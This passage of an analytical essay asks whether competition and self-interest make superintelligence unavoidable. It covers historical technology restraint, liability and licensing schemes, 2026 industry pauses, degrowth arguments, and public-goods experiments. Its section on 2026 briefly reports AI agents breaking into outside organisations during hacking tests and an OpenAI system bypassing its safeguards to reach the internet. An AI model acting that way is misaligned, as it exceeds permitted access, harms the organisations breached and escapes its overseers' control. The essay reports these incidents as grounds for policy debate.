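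Many governments banned human cloning after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, but the only worldwide agreement is a non-binding United Nations declaration. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) counts human cloning and genetic modification among the valuable technologies that countries have barely pursued, even without agreeing to hold back. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. But countries gave up little by holding back, because Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and clones of a country's best scientists would take decades to grow up.

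Arms control has a worse record. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons and had little reason to encourage a cheap alternative that poorer enemies could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths the government blamed on contaminated meat.

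The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons does have inspectors, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left before testing a bomb in 2006. Even so, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, according to Matthijs Maas in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Many of these states were under American or Soviet protection, which gave them much of the security they would have wanted from a bomb.

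### How common restraint is

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology, though he says many still need investigation. The cases include the physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and American programmes to control the weather during the Vietnam War. He thinks people underestimate how often this happens, because historians pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. When they do notice one, they may assume it would never have worked.

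The list may also make restraint look more common than it is. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. Maas suggests that American drivers abandoned electric cars partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel further. A case is evidence against the self-interest argument only if people believed that a technology would pay and still left it alone.

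AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* applies something closer to this test. It draws on three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger:

- Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and might cost a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research.
- Safety rules in the United States have made nuclear power stations about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned them altogether.
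- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month. No company did it until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods.

The people who held back in these cases may not have given up much themselves. For example, a cooler planet would benefit nearly everyone, but whoever paid for the spraying couldn't charge them for it. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. Its companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes CFCs and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that AI Impacts hasn't investigated.

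Self-interest can make regulators cautious, because they will get the blame for approving a dangerous product but probably not for rejecting a useful one. This caution can produce bad decisions. Grace reports that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for about thirty years, although the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year. But the same incentive can lead officials who care mainly about their careers to hold back a technology worth billions.

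Social norms can be just as effective while they last, because a scientist who breaks one may lose colleagues and jobs. But norms can be fragile. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

Grace gives another argument that superintelligence is not inevitable. If it would probably destroy whoever built it, it is useless, and people have no economic incentive to build a useless machine. This argument applies only to builders who recognise the danger and, unlike Miller's small investor, think their own restraint would make a difference.

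### Where the likeness to AI fails

The cases differ from AI in how much a holdout could gain, how easily others could catch it and how many people had to refrain.

| Technology | What a holdout could gain | How others could find out | Who had to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Profits on a product with substitutes | By measuring the gas in the air | A small number of chemical companies |
| Recombinant DNA in 1975 | A short lead in research | Through publications, grant reviews and colleagues | Mainly laboratories with public grants |
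| Human cloning | Very little | By learning of a birth | Anyone with the skills and equipment |
| Biological weapons | A weapon of doubtful military value | With difficulty, because ordinary laboratories can hide the work | Every state |
| Advanced AI | Profits from each new system, and perhaps military superiority | By watching large data centres, though their purpose may be unclear | A few leading developers, and more as costs fall |

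Profit is the biggest difference between AI and the technologies that people have restrained. Maas observes on Verfassungsblog that people have found it easier to abandon technologies that need many years of uncertain work and earn nothing along the way. AI companies can sell every intermediate version. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that politicians have more to lose by regulating AI than nuclear power, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later.

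Inspectors would also have a harder job than they do with nuclear power. Someone building a reactor can't conceal it for long, but a data centre training a dangerous system may look much like one updating a search engine. The whole effort could also fail if inspectors missed one dangerous superintelligence project, whereas a country that prevents nine out of ten unsafe reactors has still prevented most of the harm.

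The number of developers is more encouraging. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that the most advanced AI needs huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, so governments would have a good place to apply pressure, at least while developers need that many chips. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes there only for himself.)

### Turning harm into a cost

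Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion by releasing a system that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $2 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the release is a bad bargain for society but profitable for a developer that doesn't have to pay for the damage.

If a liability law made the developer pay for all the damage, releasing the system would lose it $10 billion on average, and it would hold the system back. But a company can't pay more than it has. If the developer is worth $500 billion, its expected bill is only $5 billion, and releasing the system is still in its financial interest. Liability also requires victims to prove who harmed them, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

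Courts could avoid part of this problem by charging more for smaller accidents that show a larger one was possible. If the system also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a minor accident, an additional penalty of $100 billion for that accident has an expected cost of $20 billion, the same as the expected damage from the catastrophe. But judges would have to estimate the size of a disaster that hadn't happened, and the method fails if the catastrophe is the first accident.

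A tax collects money in advance, so the government doesn't need to wait for harm or prove who caused it. But the tax has to be based on something measurable that rises with the danger. The government could tax the computing power used in training, but as algorithms improve, less of it is needed to reach the same capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a system just under the tax threshold two years from now could be as capable as one that needs nine times as much computing power today. A fixed ceiling on computing power would have the same problem.

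Licensing requires a developer to show that a system is safe before building or releasing it. Carlsmith thinks a company that takes a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to make at least as detailed a case for safety as the builder of a nuclear power station or an airliner. He also thinks going ahead should be illegal until a neutral third party has certified it. A licence can prevent harm too great for anyone to compensate, but only if the regulator can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. For the most advanced systems, the developer may be the only one with enough expertise to judge, and even the developer may not know whether the system is safe.

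Audits help enforce all these rules. If skipping a safety test saves a company $200 million and an auditor has a one-in-four chance of noticing, the fine must exceed $800 million to deter the company. The auditor must also be independent, because an auditor the company can replace has a reason not to look too closely.

No domestic rule binds a developer in another country, which is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within countries than between them. A treaty can make joining worthwhile by restricting trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did. Suppose a country gains 3 by staying out but loses 0.1 in trade for each member. If the treaty has ten members, the country loses only 1 and stays out, but if it has forty, the country loses 4 and should join. Access to advanced chips could serve the same purpose for AI, but only if the countries that make the chips were willing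 to withhold them. A country that could make its own chips would be harder to persuade.

Strong enforcement also has dangers. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He still favours preparing to restrain AI if safety requires it.

### What developers gave up in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to stop developing more capable systems if it couldn't make them safe enough. The new policy doesn't require a pause if the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The change protected Anthropic's position, so greed is one explanation. Another may be the company's belief that powerful AI is coming regardless. Lawfare quotes Anthropic describing its whole strategy as "a calculated bet" on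 that belief. If the belief is right, Anthropic would lose a great deal by stopping alone and do little for anyone's safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work after their systems misbehaved. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in tests that staff had set up wrongly, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but acknowledged that nothing formal obliged the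 companies to slow down.

In September, an OpenAI system bypassed its safeguards and accessed the internet, and the company stopped training and evaluating most of its best models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

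These pauses cost money, but a company that cared only about money might still have made them. A system that breaks into other companies brings lawsuits, worried customers and official investigations. Shareholders want to avoid that kind of accident, which is survivable but expensive. The pauses therefore show that incentives can stop dangerous work for weeks, but not what a developer would do about a danger that threatened everybody without threatening its profits for the next year.

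Some employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing carried little risk unless an employer took offence, but signatories who owned shares were calling for something that might make them poorer. In September, Amodei published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the speed of progress, first within the industry and then worldwide. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026), Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry had no need to slow down, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

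A company that endorses an industry-wide slowdown loses very little until the slowdown happens. A leading company may even gain, since a slowdown would keep it ahead. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that a freeze would entrench the largest developers just as many others were trying to catch up. The critics could be right about who would benefit even if the danger is real, just as DuPont gained from rules that protected the ozone layer.

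Anthropic went further on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic postponed pre-training its next flagship model from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its security by January. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time.

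Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it would use a new frontier model to help improve later ones. If Anthropic finished such a model every four months, the wait would take up about an eighth of the time between models. Amodei presented it as a first step towards slowing recursive self-improvement, the process that could produce an intelligence explosion, though the wait restrains that process only briefly.

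It is hard to say how much money the delay cost. The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) suggests that slowing down might make Anthropic more profitable. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only about $2.4 billion (27 per cent) went on serving paying customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and free users. But postponing a training run saves nothing if it goes ahead in January at the same price, and much of Anthropic's computing bill is fixed. Anthropic could also lose customers if a rival releases a better model in the meantime.

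Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each step up. They suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI decided to publish its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive. Perplexity is easier to measure than intelligence, but two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they do after further training or with better tools.

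OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future. That would be an enormous sacrifice, but the company hasn't yet had to make it. More practically, it asked for common standards, so that careful developers wouldn't lose out to faster ones. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would want such standards without becoming any less selfish.

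Anthropic has asked for laws too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted compulsory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Amodei also promised substantial financial support for the company's legislative proposals. In a November essay, he added that companies should have to assess the risks before each new training run, and that a regulator should be able to ban a model's release. A company that wanted only to look responsible would have less reason to pay for a law that let a regulator ban its models. But such a law could also keep out smaller competitors who couldn't afford to comply.

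### What governments gave up

President Trump refused to slow AI down and promised never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies gave up some privacy but no capability, and could present the accord as a reason not to pass stricter laws. The government kept the economic and military gains it expected from a fast-growing industry.

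A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about accidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement didn't require either country to stop anything, but it gave both some protection against a misunderstanding, which is useful even to governments that intend to race. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't limit their weapons either, but they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months and their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972. By then, each could count many of the other's missiles by satellite.

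In late 2026, developers were asking for binding rules, while the government best placed to impose them preferred voluntary ones. These requests make it harder to blame the absence of binding rules on corporate self-interest alone, though they don't prove that the companies would obey such rules.

### Whether the economy itself has to change

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, doubts that rules of this kind can restrain an economy that rewards growth. He imagines that engineers have solved the technical problem of making AI pursue the goals they give it, but that superintelligence emerges in an economy where governments leave nearly everything to markets. His argument has four main premises:

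1. Companies that grow fastest displace the others, whatever their managers want.
2. Advanced AI makes this selection more severe, because machines take over decisions from people who might have cared about something else.
3. Regulators will struggle to stop it, because companies gain influence over governments and voters, and nobody knows how to write a law that covers every dangerous kind of software.
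4. The pressure will therefore continue until people change the system that produces it.

Pueyo applies this to a company's reinvested earnings, which are what remains of its output after wages, payments to owners, wear and tear, and taxes. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One reinvests all its profits and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other pays half to its owners and grows by 5 per cent. After 50 years, the first will be about ten times as large as the second. If growth determines which companies survive, the survivors will pay workers as little as possible and owners nothing. The economy could then keep growing without benefiting any human.

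He finds some hope in this because rich people, who can often protect themselves from pollution or poverty, would lose their wealth and position along with everybody else, and so have a reason to support reform. He wants to replace an economy that promotes self-interest and unlimited ambition with one that promotes altruism, shared responsibility and having enough. His proposal is part of the degrowth movement, which favours a smaller economy with more sharing and democratic control.

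*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to present-day developers. AI researchers call the problem of making a system act as people intend "alignment". O'Neill and colleagues argue that people can't expect to align AI with human wellbeing if the economy that produces it has a different goal. They believe competition and profit work against safety, and that a system trained to pursue endless growth might treat people as resources. They propose limits on computing and energy, public or cooperative ownership, and a preference for specialised tools over systems that act on their own. They also want AI to meet several basic needs at once rather than maximise a single quantity.

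The claim about training is the weakest part. Developers profit from AI, but they don't train it to increase national output, and a system can be dangerous for reasons unrelated to growth. Aiming for "enough" doesn't guarantee safety either. A machine told to make as sure as possible that everyone has enough food is still maximising its certainty, and might take drastic steps to raise it from 99 per cent to 99.9.

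More fundamentally, Pueyo's first premise counts against changing motives. If the fastest-growing companies win regardless of what their managers want, kinder managers will lose to ruthless ones. Pueyo recognises this and suggests ways to change which companies succeed. Companies would publish a "common good balance sheet" of their effects on society and the environment, and customers and governments would favour those with good results. A company would then grow faster by paying its workers well or using fewer resources. This would change companies' incentives, as would most of O'Neill and colleagues' proposals. Even Pueyo's appeal to the rich relies on their self-interest, at least at first.

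Changing who owns a company doesn't necessarily change what it has to do. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit organisation and created a profit-making arm in 2019, largely because it needed more money for computing than donors would give. O'Neill and colleagues could reply that they would expect this of a non-profit in an economy built around growth. But public ownership also has a poor record. The Soviet Union had no shareholders and no commercial motive when it broke the Biological Weapons Convention. By Dafoe's argument, even a country that had given up economic growth might want superintelligence to keep up with its neighbours.

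The Montreal Protocol is the best historical evidence against Pueyo's third premise. Governments removed CFCs, a profitable product, from a growing capitalist economy, and the companies that had made them went on seeking profit. Pueyo's defenders can answer that CFCs were a single product with substitutes, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere, so the pressure to build it would return wherever the rules were weak. That is a good reason to expect restraint to need constant enforcement, but a weaker reason to postpone it until there is a new economic system. Changing the economic system would surely take longer than setting up a licensing office, and Pueyo himself warns that the opportunity for change may close well before superintelligence arrives.

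People who want growth can also want a pause in frontier AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has called for the United States and China to pause it together. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, adding that anyone who wants to benefit from the growth has to avoid the risks.

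## Whether humans stay human-like until a singularity

The last premise of the self-interest argument is that motives stay as they are until a singularity. This assumes that the people who take the final steps will be much like people today. But they might want different things, have different bodies and brains, or no longer make the important decisions. Any of these changes could happen without the others. Someone with a computer implanted in their brain could still want to get rich, and people with ordinary brains and desires could leave most decisions to machines.

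### How selfish people are now

Economists often study selfishness with a public goods game, in which players can profit from a shared project without contributing to it. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens, which were worth money. Players could keep their tokens or put them into a project that paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the giver.

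If all four gave everything, each would finish with 32 tokens. If one kept everything while the others gave everything, he would finish with 44 and the others with 24 each. Each player ends up with more tokens by keeping everything, whatever the others do, so four selfish players would give nothing and finish with 20 each.

Most people are more generous than this at first. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports that students usually give 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens on average. But contributions tend to fall as the game continues. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, between 53 and 75 per cent of players gave nothing in the tenth and last round. In the *Justine Effect* experiment, the average contribution fell from 10.98 Czech crowns to 2.98 in six rounds, or by about 23 per cent a round.

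The decline doesn't show that the players were selfish. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010) reports that many players are "conditional cooperators", who give more when they expect others to give more. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found that many of them want to give slightly less than the others do. If everybody gives 90 per cent of the group's previous average, contributions shrink towards zero even though nobody set out to give nothing.

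Fehr and Gächter also let players pay to punish one another. For one token, a player could reduce someone else's earnings for the round by 10 per cent. If three generous players each spent a token on punishing the one who kept everything, his earnings would fall from 44 to 30.8, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. A selfish player wouldn't pay for this in the last round, because punishing someone then couldn't lead to higher contributions later. But many players did pay, and average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent. In groups that kept the same members throughout, 82.5 per cent of players gave everything in the last round.

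Punishment doesn't always work so well. In *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, contributions fell for five rounds, and then allowing punishment halted the clear decline but didn't reverse it. Milder pressure may wear off. Over the 40 rounds of *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, contributions kept rising when players could fine one another, but rose only temporarily when they could merely show disapproval. But in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017) kept cooperation high over many rounds with a simple message appealing to players' goodwill.

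Groups can also use punishment to make people do harmful things, as the title of *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* suggests. An industry that looked down on developers who slowed down would be using social pressure to keep a race going.

Changing incentives can weaken this kind of pressure. In *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, Fuster and Meier paid players extra for contributing. Players then punished free riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than without the payments. A tax or subsidy meant to slow AI development might do less than expected if it made people feel that it was no longer their job to disapprove.

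### Motives in fifteen societies

Most experiments of this kind use students, so Henrich and colleagues ran theirs in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. They mainly used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum worth a day or two's wages. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. A selfish person would accept any amount, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

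No society behaved like that. Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent, compared with about 44 per cent in industrial societies. The offers often resembled how people shared things in daily life.

| Society | Average offer | Daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | Families work largely on their own |
| Hadza, Tanzania (small camps) | 27% | Hunters share meat, often because they fear gossip and exclusion |
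| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | Accepting a large gift puts people in the giver's debt |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | Hunters leave their catch for the whole camp to divide |
| Lamelara, Indonesia | 58% | Crews of a dozen or more hunt whales together |

The Au and their neighbours the Gnau often refused offers of more than half, presumably because they were wary of the obligation that came with accepting. The Orma in Kenya compared the public goods game to their custom of collecting money for schools and roads, and gave 58 per cent, while the Machiguenga gave 22 per cent.

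Two features of a society explained about two-thirds of the variation in offers between groups: how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperation, and how much they bought and sold in markets. Offers were higher where people used markets more, which fits poorly with Pueyo's view that a market economy promotes self-interest. But selling crops in a village is very different from running a company with shareholders, and data from 15 societies can't show whether market use influenced offers or the reverse.

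Henrich and colleagues conclude that everyday economic life shapes people's preferences. If they are right, motives are unlikely to stay the same while AI changes how people earn a living. People who no longer needed one another's work might become less generous, like the Machiguenga, or they might become more generous if they had plenty of everything. The experiments don't show which is more likely, because none of the societies studied had machines that could do nearly all the work.

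However, the self-interest argument doesn't depend on everyone being selfish. In a public goods game, a group that contributes half its tokens still gets half the benefit, but a group of developers may get no benefit from restraint if even one of them builds a dangerous system. If ten developers each independently abstained as reliably as members of Fehr and Gächter's best groups contributed all their tokens, the chance that all ten abstained would be about 15 per cent. Developers are also companies, whose managers may be generous with their own money but feel obliged to pursue profit with other people's.

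### When a few people are enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom includes this variety of motives in his description of the present world. He suggests there may be some future technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people had first left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent secret crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require every country to cooperate, and people have a wide and recognisably human range of motives. Many care a good deal about money, power or comfort. A few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if it did them great harm.

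How much a change of motives would help depends on who can do the damage. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, halving the number of people who wanted to use one might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because nobody knows how many people it would take to ruin civilisation, and the number could be anywhere from one to a million. If each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the true number, ruin is certain when a million people are willing. When only half a million are willing, the chance of ruin is still 95 per cent.

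Better motives would help much more if only a few powerful states could cause the disaster. Bostrom writes that two rivals who might each gain by striking first would be far less dangerous if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing two governments' attitudes is hard, but easier than changing the mind of every potential mass murderer.

Bostrom also considers an action that would save each person a share of their income but devastate civilisation if half the world did it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the population. Doubling people's altruism, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. Founders and early investors in AI companies can hope for much larger gains.

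People have sometimes given up about as much as Bostrom's more altruistic population would. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for about 60 years. Many British people had come to see a profitable business as intolerable, and Parliament banned British ships from the trade in 1807, 20 years after organised campaigning began. The navy then spent decades stopping other countries' ships. The moral objection worked largely through laws and patrols, which also restrained people who didn't share it.

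AI in some ways resembles both the case of the superpowers and that of the easy bomb. As long as building the most advanced systems takes billions of dollars, only a few companies and states can do it, and a change in what they want could make a large difference. If better algorithms and cheaper chips let thousands of groups build such systems, somebody would probably be willing to build one. Motives are therefore most useful as a restraint early on, and even then mainly to gain time for other measures. Bostrom expects them to give only partial protection, unless people somehow re-engineered human nature worldwide.

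### Values that change by themselves

Robin Hanson, the economist who commented on Miller's chapter, expects human values to change a great deal even without AI, a view Carlsmith discusses in an essay on whether people fear future machines for good reasons. Hanson argues that values have already changed dramatically, mostly because of competition, chance and new economic conditions, and that reflection had little to do with it. He expects this to continue, so people living ten generations or ten doublings of the economy from now could have values very different from ours.

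How much human values change before a singularity depends on whether they change with economic growth or with each new generation. At 3 per cent growth a year, the economy doubles ten times in about 235 years, or roughly ten generations. At 20 per cent, the growth rate Nordhaus treated as the start of a singularity, ten doublings take 38 years. If values change with the economy, much of the change could therefore happen during the approach to a singularity. If they change mainly because children grow up with different values from their parents, faster growth would leave most adults much as they were.

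Carlsmith thinks Hanson may overestimate how horrified earlier people would be by the present. If someone explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree, and preventing later generations from abolishing it would then have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason guides most changes in values. Carlsmith points out that if Hanson is right, people who care about the future have a reason to exert more control over it, because the values that prevail may seem worthless to them even after careful thought.

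He is uneasy about this conclusion because it could justify one generation in dictating to all the others. Our being glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves doesn't settle the question, since nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. People who valued suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented it.

The self-interest argument depends on which values spread. If competition selects them, they will tend to be values that help people compete. A developer who checks that each new system shares its values will be slower than one who doesn't care whether it does, and the faster developer may end up with more money and more imitators. Motives could then change a great deal without making restraint any more likely. A society that valued winning for its own sake would be harder to restrain than one that valued money, because a tax would have less effect on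 it.

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, are more hopeful about how people will change. They distinguish acting to escape danger or shortage from acting to seek something more interesting or fulfilling. They expect fear and scarcity to drive fewer decisions as technology makes resources abundant, leaving people freer to choose how to live. This could remove one reason to race. But many leaders of AI companies already have more money than they could spend and still compete, and only one company can be first no matter how rich they all become.

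### Improving motives on purpose

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think people shouldn't wait for their motives to improve by themselves. In a 2008 paper and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral psychology suits the small groups in which it evolved. People care most about those close to them and about the near future. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and a thousand deaths don't move them a thousand times as much as one. These tendencies did limited damage when a person could hurt only a few neighbours, but modern technology lets people harm millions, including future generations.

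Persson and Savulescu add that it is generally easier to do great harm than great good. For example, a driver can easily kill a crowd but rarely has the chance to save one. Making people more intelligent but not more moral could be dangerous, because more of them could then cause a catastrophe. They recommend research into drugs or genetic treatments that might strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside ordinary moral education.

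The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Harris, who thinks such treatments would threaten the freedom to do wrong. He holds that doing good is not a virtue if a person couldn't have done otherwise, and that people should become better by reasoning about what they ought to do. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who is kind by nature is no less free than someone who is cruel. A treatment that made cruel people kinder would change their choices without taking away their ability to choose.

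The practical difficulties are more serious for anyone hoping to avoid a singularity this way. A voluntary treatment would mostly attract people who already wanted to be good. A compulsory one would need a government strong enough to impose it on everybody, and such a government could probably forbid the dangerous research instead. There is also no reliable treatment. Early experiments suggested that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, but attempts to repeat them had mixed results. Some Dutch experiments found that it made people favour their own group, an effect that could make a race between two countries worse.

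Even a perfectly effective treatment for selfishness might not prevent a singularity, since unselfish developers can still misjudge the danger. The treatment would help most if rival developers faced a prisoner's dilemma.

### Enhanced brains

People could also change their bodies and brains without trying to change their motives. Vinge called this "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably a much easier way to exceed human intelligence than building a machine from scratch, because evolution has already produced the hardest parts of a human mind and engineers would only have to add to them. In 1993 he thought that a person with a doctorate and a good computer could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. He also suggested using networks to make teams more intelligent than their members.

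Each step toward intelligence amplification, such as a better search engine or a cure for paralysis, is useful by itself, so people often take it without noticing where it leads. The second premise of the self-interest argument therefore applies to intelligence amplification at least as well as it does to AI.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer, because humans would take part in whatever followed, but he came to doubt this. Humans have inherited millions of years of deadly competition, and on this view they would become more dangerous if they kept those motives without human limits. A few people with greatly amplified intelligence would form "a rather sinister elite". A machine designed from scratch might be gentler.

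Chalmers doubts that enhanced people would remain the most intelligent for long. Genes, drugs, surgery, education or implants might produce someone more intelligent than anybody now alive, who might then discover further enhancements. But as long as the mind depends on a biological brain, the speed of living cells and the brain's layout will limit it. He therefore thinks enhancement is likely to be "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion. After that, people would have to replace the biological brain entirely, or completely new systems would overtake them.

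Veitas and Weinbaum doubt that we could recognise an enhanced person as human if they were a thousand times more intelligent than the cleverest person who has ever lived. They see no sharp boundary between such a person and today's humans. People have been extending their abilities with tools for about 2.5 million years, and today's humans, "mildly augmented by technology", may give way to heavily augmented ones and to machines that need only a little human help.

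Enhancement could make restraint easier if it helped people understand the danger or negotiate better agreements, but it could also make restraint harder by increasing the number of people able to build the next system. If each developer is independently 90 per cent likely to abstain, the chance that all of them abstain is 35 per cent with ten developers and 12 per cent with twenty. Greater intelligence also makes people better at getting what they want, but doesn't by itself make them want to stop building these systems.

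### Human minds without human bodies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes in detail a world in which scientists have scanned human brains finely enough to run working copies on computers. These emulated people, or "ems", remember human lives and have human feelings, friendships and ambitions, but they don't have human bodies, and they can copy themselves and run at different speeds.

Hanson expects most emulated people to descend from a few hundred exceptionally productive humans, because employers would copy the workers they found most useful. Since copying is cheap, competition would push wages down to about the cost of running the computers. The survivors would be willing to work very hard for very little. Each might have recognisably human motives, but the population would lack much of the variety that Bostrom assumes.

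The ability to copy emulated people would weaken any restraint that relied on most people's reluctance. If 999 out of 1,000 engineers refused to work on a dangerous system, an employer could make a thousand copies of the one who agreed. Regulators working at human speed would also struggle to keep up with emulated people who thought much faster. At a thousand times human speed, an emulated person would experience a six-week pause as about 115 years.

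Brain emulation alone might not produce superintelligence. Chalmers points out that once a copy is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. But fast emulations, or large groups of them, could speed up the search for a method that does produce superintelligence, and researchers might learn how to modify emulations. A world of emulated people with human motives could therefore exist shortly before a singularity. Premise 4 would still be true in that world, even though hardly anyone taking the last steps toward the singularity would have a body.

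### Whether biology can change in time

Selecting embryos for intelligence takes at least a generation to affect who builds AI. A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 would turn 25 in about 2052. Parents who use IVF can already pay companies to compare their embryos' genes. If scientists could measure everything that genes contribute to intelligence, choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11 points. This assumes that embryos from the same parents differ by a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and that the best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average. Present predictions are much weaker, and a 2019 study estimated the likely gain at about 2.5 points. That is slightly less than the rise per decade in average IQ test scores in rich countries through much of the twentieth century.

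Brain implants could affect adults sooner, but they are at an early stage. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded partly to help people keep up with AI, put its first device into a patient in January 2024 and had implanted about a dozen by September 2025. Its patients can't use their hands because of paralysis, so they use the devices to control computers with their thoughts. In 2023, researchers at Stanford helped a woman who had lost intelligible speech to communicate through an implant at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. Restoring abilities that most people have, as these devices do, is a different problem from making a healthy person more intelligent. Healthy people would also need a very good reason to accept brain surgery.

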